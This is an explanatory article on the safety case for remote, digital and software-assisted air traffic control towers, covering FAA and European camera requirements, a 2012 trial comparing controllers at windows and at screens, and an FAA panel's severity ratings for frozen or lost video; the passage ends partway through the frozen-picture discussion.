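# Remote and AI-Assisted Air Traffic Control Towers: The Safety Case for and Against Replacing On-Site Controllers

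## What tower controllers do and what a remote or AI-assisted tower changes

Controllers in an air traffic control tower direct aircraft on an airport's runways and taxiways and in the air nearby. They have traditionally worked in a room with windows, high enough to overlook the whole airfield. Since the mid-2010s, some airports have instead used remote towers, where controllers watch the airfield through cameras and screens from another place, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away. Engineers have also built software that tracks aircraft and warns of collisions, which raises the question of whether software could direct the traffic itself.

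Moving the controller, giving the controller software help and letting software control the traffic are separate proposals, and evidence for one is not enough to justify the others. Putting any of them into service requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Its *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) for Non-Federal Applications* (2021) assumes that every installation will have an approved local safety case, so an argument that holds at a quiet airport does not automatically apply to a busy one.

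### One arrival and one departure

A small American airport with one runway and a conventional tower is typically surrounded by Class D airspace, which generally reaches from the ground to 2,500 feet above the airfield and, according to the FAA's *Remote Tower Systems Concept of Operations (ConOps)* (2020), about five miles outwards. Most of the traffic flies under visual flight rules, which are for flying in good visibility and require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Controllers put these aircraft in order, tell pilots about one another and control the use of the runway, but they are not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart in the air. A local controller handles the runway and the air around it while a ground controller handles the taxiways, though one person may do both jobs in quiet hours.

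The pilot of an arriving light aircraft must make radio contact before entering the airspace, giving their position and saying they intend to land. The local controller looks in that direction, with binoculars if necessary. Another aircraft is already in the traffic pattern, the rectangular circuit flown around a runway before landing. The controller decides that the newcomer will land second and tells the pilot where to look for the first aircraft. Once the pilot accepts an instruction to follow that aircraft, the pilot is responsible for staying safely behind it.

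Next, the controller decides whether to give a clearance, which is permission for an aircraft to do something, such as land, take off or cross a runway. The controller checks the wind and scans the runway from end to end for hazards, such as an aircraft that is slow to turn off, a maintenance truck close to the edge, or deer on the grass. If the runway will not be free in time, the controller tells the pilot to go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. Otherwise the aircraft lands and leaves the runway without delay, and the ground controller gives the pilot a route to parking.

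A departing pilot first tells the ground controller where the aircraft is and asks to taxi, because nobody may enter the movement area (the runways and taxiways) without approval. The ground controller gives a route that ends at a painted line short of the runway. If the pilot will fly on instruments, the tower also coordinates with the radar facility that will take over the flight. The local controller then judges whether the aircraft has time to line up, accelerate and lift off before the next arrival. After clearing the aircraft for take-off, the controller keeps watching, since the pilot may abandon the take-off or an engine may fail.

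A runway incursion is the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway's protected area, such as when an aircraft or vehicle crosses the painted line without permission. Regulators grade incursions by risk, from A, a collision narrowly avoided, to D, no immediate danger. A lost pilot or a controller's mistaken clearance can cause one. Pilots are a check on the controller because they must refuse any clearance that would put the aircraft in jeopardy.

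Controllers do most of this work by sight, but they also rely on pilots' reports, wind and weather instruments, and calls from airport staff. They set the runway lights. If an aircraft's radio fails, they use a signal light gun, a hand-held lamp with white, green and red beams, to approve or forbid what the pilot is about to do. Engine noise helps too. *Guidance Material for Remote and Digital Towers* (2023), from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers, recommends considering airfield sound in digital towers that handle many small, unscheduled aircraft, because it can help the controller locate them.

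Tower controllers rely on different information from radar controllers, who have long worked in windowless rooms far from the aircraft they direct. A radar controller watches symbols on a display and keeps instrument flights a fixed distance apart, typically three to five nautical miles. A tower controller may have one aircraft leaving the runway as another crosses its threshold, and needs to notice things a radar symbol does not show, such as a truck that has begun to roll. The FAA counted 220 of its own towers without surface surveillance (equipment that displays the positions of aircraft and vehicles on the airfield) before it began a programme that has put a new display into 100 towers. The view from the window is therefore a tower controller's main source of information, and any replacement has to supply whatever the controller got from it.

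### The 24 services

The FAA's 2021 assessment divides the work of a Class D tower into 24 services in six groups.

| Group | Number | What the controller manages |
|---|---|---|
| Ground movement | 7 | Taxiing; order and spacing on the ground; runway separation; take-off instructions; cancelled and aborted take-offs; ground conflicts; limits on traffic flow |
| Airborne | 7 | Overflights; departures; arrivals; order and spacing in the air; go-arounds and missed approaches; airborne conflicts; airspace violations |
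| Weather | 1 | Information on weather and severe weather |
| Special operations and emergencies | 5 | Unsafe conditions; special operations; uncontrolled objects or aircraft; emergency response; unusual situations |
| Communication with pilots | 2 | Radio communication; clearances, instructions and information |
| Flight plans | 2 | Flight plans; amendments to them |

The FAA intends a remote tower to offer the same 24 services as a conventional tower, without pilots noticing a difference. In 2021, it accepted cameras in place of the window for most of the job, but with limits. It did not authorise remote towers to use tower-applied visual separation, in which a controller keeps two aircraft apart by watching both of them. Remote towers also may not routinely run traffic in opposite directions on the same runway; under the assessment, this is reserved for cases such as an aircraft with priority.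 Controllers may not rely on the camera picture alone to space arriving aircraft from one another and from aircraft passing overhead, so each site has to add procedures, such as fixed ways of joining the traffic pattern.

Some of the 24 tasks are also much harder to automate than others. Software can pass on an amended flight plan well because that involves moving data. "Manage unusual situation" is harder because a designer cannot list in advance everything it covers.

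### Five arrangements, from a staffed tower to none

Proposals to change the tower differ in how much they remove from it. In all five arrangements below, the pilot flies the aircraft, so "acts" refers to whoever issues the clearance.

| Arrangement | Who sees | Who decides | Who acts | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed tower with windows | Controller, by eye | Controller | Controller, by radio | Nothing |
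| Digital tower on the airfield | Controller, on screens | Controller | Controller, by radio | The window |
| Remote tower for one airport | Controller elsewhere, on screens | Controller elsewhere | Controller elsewhere, by radio | The window and the controller's presence |
| One controller for several airports | One controller, on several sets of screens | The same controller | The same controller, by radio | Also the controller's undivided attention |
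| Software control | Sensors, with software interpreting their data | Software | Software | The controller |

Public discussion often confuses the second and third arrangements, which is partly why the FAA is replacing the term "remote tower" with "digital tower." Its page *Digital Tower (DT) Systems* explains that the older name implied a control room away from the airport, whereas the room may be on or off the airport. At Bartow Executive Airport in Florida, one of the first American sites, controllers work in a control room on the field (Airport Improvement, *Bartow Executive Redefines Air Traffic Control With Digital Tower*, 2025).

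A remote tower centre houses the control rooms of one or more remote towers, and each controller there can still handle just one airport. The two Swedish centres, at Sundsvall and Stockholm, each have four control rooms, and each room is connected to a single airport, according to *Delivering air traffic services remotely* by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research. Each centre uses roughly 40 to 50 controllers, or ten to twelve per airport. In the fourth arrangement, one controller serves two or more airports at the same time. CANSO calls this "multiple" mode and treats it as a significant change from conventional working, because it depends on how well a controller can follow separate traffic pictures at once. The FAA's 2021 assessment covers only systems that serve one airport.

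The same equipment also has two uses that don't replace on-site controllers. An airport can keep a camera-and-screen room as a backup for when its ordinary tower is unusable, and a conventional tower can add cameras to cover blind spots or thermal imaging for use at night.

The table has no separate row for software assistance because any of the first four arrangements can include it. Approach Runway Verification, which the FAA (2024) has been installing in towers across the United States, gives controllers visual and audible alerts but leaves the response to them, and it doesn't require a remote tower. The remote tower that the FAA assessed in 2021 was "visual-only", meaning that it provided a camera picture but had no integrated surveillance source to track aircraft. A conventional tower may therefore have more automation than a remote one. Controllers remain responsible for managing traffic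 even at the new American digital towers, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Starts Digital Tower Service at Two U.S. Airports, Names Five More* (2026). The largest change in the table is in the last row, where software makes the decision.

### The airport with no controller

Many small airports have no tower, so pilots coordinate with each other over a shared radio frequency. A pilot approaching to land listens for other traffic, announces a position and an intention ("five miles west, landing"), joins the traffic pattern and repeats the announcement on each leg. Pilots on the ground also listen and announce before entering the runway. Nobody issues clearances, so pilots depend on making these calls, hearing those of others and looking out for other aircraft, some of which may legally have no radio. Flights on instruments still deal with a radar facility, but its controllers cannot see the runway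 and usually have to hold one flight back until another has landed or departed.

A new tower changes how an airport handles traffic, whether its controllers look through windows or at screens. The FAA's 2020 concept lists the effects: pilots flying under visual flight rules need a radio and must talk to the controller, all pilots must follow instructions for landing and departure, controllers watch traffic and tell pilots about it, and instrument flights move more efficiently.

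Much of the disagreement over remote towers comes from comparing them with different things. When a remote tower is compared with a staffed one, its proponents have to show that its cameras, screens and data links lose nothing that matters. At an airport with no controller, a remote tower adds a trained observer, so it could be an improvement even if the picture is somewhat worse than the view from a window. Sweden and the United States started from different comparisons. The Swedish airports already had air traffic services, and the operators wanted to provide them with less idle staff time. The FAA presents the technology chiefly as an option for airports that cannot afford a conventional tower, and the next five airports on its list have no such tower.

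The second comparison is easier to pass, but a remote or AI-assisted tower could still fail it. Pilots who have a clearance may look for other aircraft less carefully than pilots who know they have no controller, although they still have a duty to see and avoid. A controller with a false picture of the traffic could then cause a collision that the pilots would have avoided on their own. Passing this comparison also does not justify closing a tower that is already staffed.

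### A short history

Japan has provided flight information remotely since 1974, according to CANSO. Staff in this service inform pilots but do not issue clearances. Work on camera-based towers began in the early 2000s. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) was among the first to study them, and in 2006 Sweden's state air traffic provider, LFV, started experiments with the manufacturer Saab. LFV and Saab began a full-scale project in 2010 with no standards to follow. They had to persuade airlines, regulators and the public with a safety assessment that covered issues ranging from display faults to how controllers use digital tools.

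Sources disagree slightly about when the first remote tower service began. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the Sundsvall centre went live in 2014, and the FAA dates the Swedish approval to that autumn, while CANSO dates the first service that fully complied with international rules to April 2015. Most likely, approval came first and regular service began some months later. Stockholm's centre followed in 2019, and in 2021 London City became the first international airport to rely entirely on a remote tower. Norway now has the largest centre, which handles more than a dozen airfields, according to AIN's *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (2026).

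The United States moved more slowly. From 2007 to 2011 the FAA studied a similar idea for large airports and concluded that the technology was not mature enough. Saab then installed a system at Leesburg, Virginia, which provided live service from 2018. The FAA judged it operationally viable in 2021 but ended the programme in June 2023, after Saab withdrew from the design approval process (Ryan, 2026, *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports*). Leesburg's controllers moved into a temporary mobile tower. A second trial, at Fort Collins, Colorado, also stopped.

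In September 2026 the FAA gave its first design approval to the Austrian company Frequentis, for airports with a single runway in Class D airspace. Bartow started service that month, and on 6 November the FAA announced that both Bartow and Kenai, in Alaska, were in operation.

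## How cameras and screens replace the window

A digital tower replaces the window with cameras on a mast, computers that compress their video, a network that carries it, and screens in the control room. Each stage can remove detail or add delay, so the controller sees a processed, slightly delayed picture of the airfield. A zoom camera usually replaces binoculars. Microphones pick up airfield sound, and the controller aims a signal lamp from the control room.

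The American figures come from the FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Minimum Functional and Performance Requirements for Non-federal Applications*, a June 2024 draft for airports with a single runway in Class D airspace. The FAA still listed the draft as its current technical requirements in August 2026. In its request for proposals for up to 50 systems, the agency also asks for a continuous 360-degree view and low latency, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks remote air traffic control tower tech for U.S. airports*.

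Europe's main reference is ED-240, published by EUROCAE, an organisation that writes technical standards for aviation equipment. The current edition is ED-240B, *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (2023). The European figures below come from the 2018 edition, ED-240A, which includes the reasons for many of its limits. EUROCAE aims to publish the next edition by the end of 2026 and plans to cover artificial intelligence in later updates.

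### From the airfield to the screen

Several fixed cameras stand on the mast, each pointing in a different direction. EUROCAE describes a DLR research system at Braunschweig airport, in Germany, whose eight high-definition cameras covered all 360 degrees. Each camera produced 30 images a second, with about two million pixels per image and 12 bits per pixel. Together the cameras produced roughly six gigabits a second, more than many telecom links can carry.

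An encoder compresses the video, typically by sending only what has changed since the previous frame. Heavy compression can blur a small, pale aircraft into a pale sky. There is less need to compress at Bartow, where, according to Airport Improvement, a fibre-optic network links the mast to a control room about 600 feet away. An operator serving a distant airport has to weigh detail and frame rate against the cost of the link.

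The video travels in small packets that arrive at slightly uneven intervals. This can distort a controller's impression of an aircraft's speed, so the receiving computer holds the packets in a buffer and releases them at a steady rate. A longer buffer makes motion smoother but delays the picture more. Lost packets cannot be resent in time, so part of the image may be briefly damaged.

A decoder rebuilds the camera images and stitches them into a panorama. If neighbouring images came from different moments, an aircraft passing from one camera's view to the next could appear twice or briefly vanish.

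At Bartow, 15 screens in a 130-degree arc show the full 360-degree view. If the picture is compressed evenly, an aircraft directly to the right of the mast appears only about 33 degrees right of centre. Supporters at the airport call this layout a safety benefit because controllers can see what is behind them without turning away from the runway. But directions on the screens no longer match directions outside, so controllers have to learn the new geometry.

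| Property | FAA draft (2024) | EUROCAE (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| View | Continuous 360 degrees | Depends on the installation |
| Frame rate | At least 25 a second | More than 1 a second, and enough for the controller's work |
| Latency | At most 1 second | At most 1 second |
| Timing of stitched images | Within one frame of each other | System clock within 0.1 second of an external reference |
| Time to swing the zoom camera 60 degrees | Within 2 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
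| Magnification | At least 7 times | No minimum |

### What one second of delay does

Latency is the delay between an event on the airfield and its appearance on the controller's screen. At the maximum permitted latency of one second, an aircraft flying at 120 knots is about 62 metres ahead of its image. A light single-engine aircraft lands at roughly half that speed and would be about 30 metres ahead.

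If two aircraft follow each other at the same speed, the screen shows the correct gap between them because both images are equally late. If one aircraft is landing at 120 knots while another stands on the runway, the one-second delay makes the gap look 62 metres longer than it is. That is about 7% of 3,000 feet, the shortest same-runway separation that the FAA expects controllers to judge against landmarks. The error is small for routine spacing, but the delay matters more in an emergency. An aircraft 500 metres from the threshold at that speed is eight seconds away, and one of those seconds passes before the controller can react.

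EUROCAE took the one-second limit from existing standards for ground surveillance sensors and judged it reasonable for remote towers. The limit therefore did not come from an experiment on how much delay a tower controller can tolerate.

Regulators also have to decide how many frames a second are enough, and the two documents differ widely. The answer probably depends on the task, because a rate high enough for noticing an aircraft may be too low for judging its braking. Fürstenau and Ellis (2015), in *Videopanorama Frame Rate Requirements Derived from Visual Discrimination of Deceleration*, had 13 controllers watch simulated landings and predict whether each aircraft would stop in time to turn off the runway. This requires seeing how quickly the aircraft slows down, which is harder when motion is jerky. Jakobi and Hagl (2018), in *Effects of Lower Frame Rates in a Remote Tower Environment*,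 looked at visual detection, physiological stress and perceived video quality. EUROCAE cites their conclusion that lower rates might also be good enough.

### Zoom, sound and the signal lamp

The zoom camera turns and tilts to give a close view of one place. EUROCAE requires it to respond within a quarter of a second of the controller's input. The FAA also accepts digital zoom, or short-range binoculars pointed at the screens. Neither is equivalent to a zoom camera, because enlarging an image reveals no extra detail unless the original camera recorded more than the screen was showing.

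Microphones on the airfield feed loudspeakers in the control room, with a delay of less than one second. The FAA recommends directional sound, so that the noise of an engine on the left of the picture comes from the left. The sound system must be independent of the controllers' radio.

If an aircraft's radio fails, the controller can point the remote signal lamp at anything on the main display. The lamp must be able to swing through 180 degrees within four seconds. A pilot in flight acknowledges the signal by rocking the wings by day or flashing the lights by night. The controller has to see this on the display, so even this backup depends on picture quality.

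### Detecting, recognising and identifying

Requirements for camera towers divide seeing into separate tasks, an approach that goes back to John Johnson's 1958 work on military imaging. Detecting means noticing that something is there. Recognising means telling what general class it belongs to, such as aircraft or truck. Identifying means telling which particular type or individual it is. Each task needs a more detailed image than the one before.

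EUROCAE sets no requirement for identification, reasoning that a controller can hardly identify an aircraft on camera without reading its registration. In practice, a controller often knows from the radio which aircraft should be where and checks that the picture matches. The FAA treats this check as a separate task, called verifying.

The FAA's *Remote Tower System Pilot Program Operational Visual Requirements* (2023) lists 89 things that a controller must be able to see in ideal conditions. They include a pedestrian on the runway, any known object the size of a deer or larger, and the moment a departing aircraft leaves the ground. The controller must be able to do the runway and traffic-pattern tasks on the main fixed panorama, without searching for the aircraft with a zoom camera. When judging the relative positions of two aircraft, the controller must see both in the same continuous view,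 because separate screens may differ in scale and viewpoint.

The FAA loosened its requirement for detecting aircraft after testing systems at two sites. In 2019 it required detection three nautical miles from the active runway. It now measures the three miles from the camera mast and requires detection in at least half of observations. The FAA argues that this is closer to how a conventional tower works and to what the human eye can do. But a system can meet the requirement while its controllers miss nearly half of the aircraft at that distance, so they also need pilots' radio reports.

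The FAA has each manufacturer state the distances at which its system supports each task. In Europe, under EUROCAE's *ED-240A Ch.1* (2021), the service provider specifies the objects controllers need to detect or recognise in each area. Neither the FAA nor EUROCAE prescribes a number of pixels.

### How many pixels an aircraft covers

Each pixel of the Braunschweig panorama covered an angle of two arcminutes, or one-thirtieth of a degree. The human eye can resolve about one arcminute in good conditions. The number of pixels across an object is its size divided by the width that one pixel covers at that distance:

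pixels = object size ÷ (distance × angle per pixel in radians)

At two nautical miles (3,704 metres), a pixel spanning two arcminutes covers about 2.2 metres. EUROCAE's example of a light aircraft has a body 8.2 metres long and 2.25 metres wide and high. The body fills about one pixel when seen from the front, and is about four pixels long and one high from the side. The wings of a typical light aircraft, about 11 metres across, would span five pixels from the front, but they are so much thinner than a pixel that they would mostly blend into the sky.

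At best, the controller might notice a dot. One pixel cannot show whether the wheels are down or the wings are level. It also gives almost no indication of closing speed, because an aircraft approaching at 60 knots would grow only from about 1.0 to 1.1 pixels in ten seconds. Sideways movement is much easier to see, because the dot shifts by a whole pixel for every 2.2 metres the aircraft moves. True sevenfold optical magnification would make the body about seven pixels wide, which may be enough to tell what sort of object it is.

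DLR's measurements at Braunschweig, made in clear daylight, show how far its system could see:

| Target | Panorama: detected | Panorama: recognised | Zoom camera: detected | Zoom camera: recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dornier 328 (about 30 seats) on final approach | 5,700 m | 2,200 m | 14,300 m | 6,600 m |
| Cessna 172 (light aircraft) on the ground | 2,400 m | 1,500 m | Not measured | Not measured |
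| Pickup vehicle | 1,500 m | 900 m | Over 2,000 m | Over 2,000 m |
| Person | 500 m | 300 m | Over 1,500 m | 1,500 m |

The Cessna's detection range is well under two nautical miles, although an aircraft may be easier or harder to see against the sky than on the ground. The figures for a person are more worrying, because a controller using this panorama from a mast beside the middle of a 1,500-metre runway would probably not notice someone standing at either end, 750 metres away, unless the zoom camera happened to point there. To meet the FAA's 2023 requirements at such an airport, a system would need finer detail than this research system had.

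### Controllers at a window and controllers at screens

The most direct comparison took place over four days in July 2012 at Erfurt-Weimar airport in Germany, where DLR and the German air traffic provider DFS tested eight tower controllers in pairs. One controller in each pair sat in the tower, while the other sat in a ground-floor room of the same building with no view outside. The controller downstairs had a zoom camera and five 40-inch screens showing a 200-degree panorama at two arcminutes per pixel. Both had radar, and they swapped places for a second session. A separate working controller directed the traffic.

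A DLR research aircraft flew up to 14 circuits per session, each lasting about ten minutes. On each circuit it performed or omitted certain manoeuvres, such as rocking its wings or lowering its landing gear. Experimenters asked both controllers the same questions at the same moment and gave them limited time to answer.

Friedrich and Möhlenbrink (2013), in *Which data provide the best insight?*, counted only the questions that both controllers answered. Controllers did nearly as well at the screens as at the window, except when judging whether the landing lights were on. They were right about descents 82% of the time at the screens and 86% at the window, and about landing gear 95% of the time at the screens and 94% at the window. For landing lights, they were right 44% of the time at the screens and 83% at the window, though the wording of that question confused some participants, which may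 have contributed to the difference.

Fürstenau, Mittendorf and Friedrich (2014), in *Model-Based Analysis of Two-Alternative Decision Errors*, analysed the same trial but counted a failure to answer as an error. The result changed considerably:

| Question | Correct when it happened: window | Correct when it happened: screens | Wrong when it did not happen: window | Wrong when it did not happen: screens |
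|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings rocking? | 81% | 60% | 20% | 39% |
| Landing gear down? | 91% | 77% | 22% | 37% |
| Landing lights off? | 94% | 65% | 28% | 72% |
| Altitude changing? | 77% | 70% | 12% | 6% |
| On the glide path? | 88% | 88% | 33% | 22% |

The screens were significantly worse for the first three questions, which controllers had to answer by sight, but not for the last two, where radar gave the altitude. The wing-rocking result matters in practice because a pilot without a radio rocks the aircraft's wings to acknowledge a light signal in daylight.

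Whether the screens failed depends largely on how missing answers are scored. Fürstenau and colleagues argue that tower controllers are trained to decide only when they are nearly certain, so not answering suggests that they could not see well enough. A controller with live traffic could instead ask the pilot or keep looking, but one who cannot tell in time whether an aircraft's wheels are down has lost a chance to warn its pilot. The deficit also remained when the analysis treated half of the missing answers as correct, so it does not depend on counting them all as wrong.

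One likely cause of the extra errors at the screens is the time spent on the zoom camera. The aircraft's wheels were 0.65 metres across, too small to see on the panorama beyond about 500 metres, so controllers had to find the aircraft with the zoom camera first. Fürstenau and colleagues measured time pressure as the time a controller needed divided by the time available. For the landing-gear task, controllers had ten seconds and took an average of 8.1 at the window and 9.2 at the screens. Time pressure cannot explain everything, because errors on the rocking-wings task roughly doubled even though the average times were almost identical, at 13.8 and 14.0 seconds out of 20. The researchers also point to contrast, resolution and training. They propose a curve linking errors to time pressure, but it has two adjustable parameters and only two measured points per task, which are too few to test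 it.

The controllers tended to disagree that the remote position would let them handle traffic at least as safely as the tower, rating the statement an average of 2.25 on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). They complained about the quality of the panorama, a zoom camera that shook in the wind, and a 200-degree view that did not cover a traffic circuit to the south.

The trial was small, and its conditions favored the window. Participants had years of practice with windows but only 30 minutes of training on the zoom camera, and the equipment is now 14 years old. A modern system with finer pixels and a full 360-degree view should do better, but the trial cannot show by how much. The trial does support the FAA's later rule that controllers must be able to perform runway and traffic-pattern tasks using the fixed panorama.

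More recent studies have mostly measured things other than what controllers can see. In tests at Jersey Airport, in the Channel Islands, controllers' ratings of their situational awareness did not differ significantly between the remote and conventional towers, according to International Airport Review's *Visualising the sky better at Jersey Airport's remote air traffic control tower*. *From Tower to Center* followed controllers through training for a German remote tower centre. Their results improved between the first exercise and the final exam, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *Optimization of the Light Environment for the Remote Control Tower* (2026) examined how screen brightness and colour temperature affect trainees' vision and fatigue. These studies help in designing control rooms and training, but controllers' ratings cannot replace a test of what they see.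 At Erfurt, the ratings and the scores on answered questions gave opposite results.

### What a flat picture loses

A screen removes some cues to depth. One is the slight difference between the two eyes' views, but this helps little at airfield distances. For eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, the difference in angle to an object one kilometre away is about 13 arcseconds, close to the smallest that people can perceive. Losing the ability to move may matter more. A controller in a tower can take a few steps to see past a pillar or tell apart two aircraft that overlap in view, while a fixed camera always views the airfield from the same position.

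Other cues remain visible on a screen, including apparent size, overlap and movement against the background. Movement is especially important. *Static and Motion-Based Visual Features Used by Airport Tower Controllers*, which draws on interviews and discussions with 24 controllers or supervisors, found that visual cues are particularly useful for anticipated separation, in which a controller clears an aircraft before the required gap exists because they can see that it soon will exist. Low resolution and uneven frame timing weaken these cues.

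Most cameras also handle contrast less well than the eye, and can lose detail in either a bright sky or a shaded taxiway when both are in view. Low sun makes this worse. The FAA requires a way to balance the exposure, which it compares to drawing the shades in a conventional tower. At Erfurt, controllers often could not find the aircraft on the screens soon enough to judge its landing lights, and their answers about the lights were no better than guesses.

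Both the FAA and EUROCAE specify visual range in clear daylight. EUROCAE explains that it chose the easiest conditions because a system that fails in them will probably fail in others too. A system that passes in daylight may still do badly at night or in rain, so each airport needs its own tests in the conditions it expects.

Weather also affects the equipment. A raindrop that a controller could look around on a large window can cover much of the view through a small lens. Insects, dust, ice and birds cause similar trouble. The FAA requires equipment to deal with them, and the picture must stay steady enough to use in winds of 56 miles per hour, or 45 with half an inch of ice on the mast. Controllers can usually see these problems, but they may not notice when a picture freezes.

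### What cameras can show that a window cannot

Thermal infrared cameras form an image from heat, so they can show an aircraft, a person or an animal in complete darkness. Airport Improvement, drawing on the people who installed the system at Bartow, reports that the cameras there also pick up aircraft in fog or rain. Dense fog still weakens infrared, however. The FAA treats infrared as optional and requires a visible-light picture, so an approved system need not show more at night than a person could see through a window.

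Cameras can also cover areas that controllers cannot see from a tower. A conventional tower has one viewpoint, and a hangar or terminal may hide part of a taxiway from it. A camera placed near the blind spot can show the hidden area, and objects there cover more pixels because they are closer to the camera. EUROCAE compares this to building additional towers. In an American system, the extra views can only supplement the main panorama, because the FAA requires the panorama to keep a single viewpoint.

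Software can then draw information on the picture. Bartow's system can highlight the active runway, put boxes around aircraft and label them with their registration, speed, distance and altitude. The labels use ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position, usually derived from satellite navigation. Labels can identify aircraft only a few pixels wide, which a controller could not identify from the panorama alone or with the unaided eye. The controller also doesn't have to look back and forth between the view and a separate display.

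Labels can also hide things in the picture, so the FAA requires that they not interfere with the controller's work and recommends a single control that removes them all. The FAA also does not accept a drawn landmark in place of a real one when a controller judges an aircraft's position. An aircraft that does not broadcast ADS-B has no such label, so the controller has to find it in the picture without one.

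## What happens when the picture freezes, lags or disappears

Unlike a window, a digital tower's screens can go dark or keep showing an outdated scene. In 2020, the FAA assembled a panel with nine voting members to judge how much harm each failure could do. Seven came from FAA offices. The other two came from the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), a controllers' union, and Professional Aviation Safety Specialists (PASS), which represents the technicians who maintain the FAA's equipment. The FAA's 2021 safety assessment records their ratings, votes and disagreements.

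The panel rated severity, meaning the worst credible outcome of a failure, and left its likelihood for later. On the FAA's scale, a failure is minor if it could lead to a category C runway incursion, in which there is ample time or distance to avoid a collision. It is major if it could lead to category B, in which a collision is a serious possibility. Category D counts as minimal, category A as hazardous and a collision as catastrophic. Under another of the scale's criteria, a failure is also major if it could force a pilot to abandon a landing at or near the threshold.

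### A dark screen and a false picture

The panel distinguished between loss of function, when the system stops giving information, and misleading information, when it shows something false that looks normal. If the screens go dark, the controller knows immediately that something is wrong and can warn pilots by radio. But a controller who sees a false picture has no reason to stop giving clearances and may send an aircraft onto an occupied runway. The pilot may not catch the mistake either. Some panel members feared that pilots would follow the controller's instructions until the last possible moment because they would assume the tower could see the runway.

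This is why a false picture can be worse than none. When a screen goes dark, the danger ends once the controller has stopped or handed over the traffic, but a false picture remains dangerous until somebody notices it. The FAA's general guidance on surveillance equipment similarly treats the loss of aircraft positions as minor in light traffic and major in heavy traffic, but false positions as major in any traffic.

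A picture can mislead the controller by freezing, by running late by the same amount on every screen, or by running later on some screens than on others. Uneven delay distorts the apparent distance between aircraft on different screens. If the screen showing the final approach ran five seconds late while the runway screen had no delay, an aircraft approaching at 120 knots would be about 310 metres closer to the runway than it appeared. The controller might notice the fault if the same aircraft showed up on two screens at once, but an equal delay on every screen would not produce that clue.

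### The 15 hazards

| Part of the system | Failure | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Loss of a critical area (runway, short final approach or the turn before it) | Major |
| Picture | Loss of a non-critical area | Minimal |
| Picture | Screens out of step with one another | Major |
| Picture | Same delay on all screens | Major |
| Picture | Frozen image | Major |
| Signal lamp | No signal | Minimal |
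| Signal lamp | Lamp does not point or track accurately | Minimal |
| Signal lamp | Wrong colour or sequence | Minimal |
| Airfield sound | Total loss | Minimal |
| Airfield sound | Loss of one microphone or speaker | Minimal |
| Airfield sound | Delayed sound | Minimal |
| Airfield sound | Sound from the wrong direction | Minimal |
| Airfield sound | Distracting noise or volume | Minimal |
| Maintenance terminal | Shuts the system down during operations | Minor or major |
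| Maintenance terminal | Faulty set-up leads to misleading information | Major |

The panel was unanimous about the signal lamp and the airfield sound. Conventional towers are not required to let controllers hear the airfield, and experience at Leesburg suggested that service could continue indefinitely without sound. The panel thought a wrong lamp signal would do little harm because the controller would be watching the aircraft closely and would soon see it respond. That may be optimistic, since controllers at the Erfurt screens missed many more wing-rocking manoeuvres than those at the window.

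Technicians configure and repair the system from a maintenance terminal. The FAA rates an accidental shutdown from this terminal as minor in its summary and final hazard list, but as major in its worksheet and its account of the panel's discussion. The "minor" entries are probably left over from an earlier version. According to an appendix, the panel gave the shutdown the same rating as a lost picture, because both affect the controller in the same way, and that rating later rose from minor to major. The discrepancy made little practical difference, because the FAA eventually set the same development standards for the shutdown and the lost picture.

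### The vote on a sudden loss

The panel argued at length about how severe a sudden loss of the picture over the critical area would be. It first rated the loss minor, by seven votes to two. NATCA and PASS objected, and the panel met again on 14 October 2020 to hear their reasons in full. It then rated the loss major, by five votes to four.

The case for rating the failure as major rested on a scenario with two aircraft. The screens go dark while one is on final approach and the other is waiting beside the runway, cleared for take-off. The controller cannot see whether or when the departing aircraft starts to move, and so cannot step in if it rolls onto the runway too late. If the arriving pilot does not notice it in time, the result could be a category B incursion or a landing abandoned at the threshold.

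Experts advising the panel estimated that the controller would need 60 to 120 seconds to reach ATC-Zero, the state in which a control facility can no longer provide its service and hands over or stops traffic. Even a slow aircraft, approaching at 60 knots, covers one to two nautical miles in that time, so an aircraft already on short final approach would reach the runway before ATC-Zero was in place. The experts expected the controller's stress to peak at the start and ease as radio calls restored some idea of where everyone was.

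Members who favoured a "minor" rating replied that the controller would still have a radio and a pad listing call signs, aircraft types and flight details. The controller could immediately cancel all landing clearances and stop traffic on the ground. These members also relied on pilots' duty to see and avoid other aircraft. Pilots scan the runway before landing and would go around if they saw another aircraft rolling onto it. Members who opposed the rating answered that no controller in the existing system loses the whole view in an instant, and that nobody had verified the procedures for coping with such a loss.

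The panel voted separately on three kinds of effect, and the result was even closer than it appears from the final count. Members rated the effects on flight crews major by five to four, but they rated the effects on air traffic services minor by six to three and those on equipment minor by five to four. The highest rating prevailed, so the vote on flight crews decided the result. The panel member from Flight Standards, the FAA branch that oversees pilots and airlines, had voted for minor.

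Neither side had data on how controllers behave in the first seconds after such a loss. The assessment assumes that controllers and pilots respond without error. This assumption favours the minor rating, because a startled controller is more likely to make a mistake. However, one prompt radio call telling the arriving pilot to go around would resolve the unions' scenario. The right rating therefore depends heavily on how well controllers have practised responding to a dark screen.

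The panel did not consider hazards that arise after ATC-Zero, because conventional towers can reach that state too. This leaves out how often each kind of tower reaches it. If screens fail more often than windows become unusable, pilots at a remote tower will more often have to manage without a controller.

### The dissent on a frozen picture

The scenario for a frozen picture is almost the same. One aircraft is on final approach and another has a take-off clearance, but the screen freezes while the second aircraft is still waiting. The picture continues to show it waiting as it moves onto the runway. By the time the controller notices and cancels the take-off clearance, a category B incursion could have occurred.

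Most of the experts thought a controller would notice a freeze fairly soon. The controller might hear an engine while nothing moved on screen, a pilot might report a position that did not match the picture, or an aircraft might vanish between a frozen screen and a working one. The experts expected a freeze to be harder to notice in low light and easier at a busy airport, where aircraft are almost always moving. The FAA offers remote towers mainly to quiet airports, where a freeze would go unnoticed for longer but would also be less likely to coincide with a conflict.

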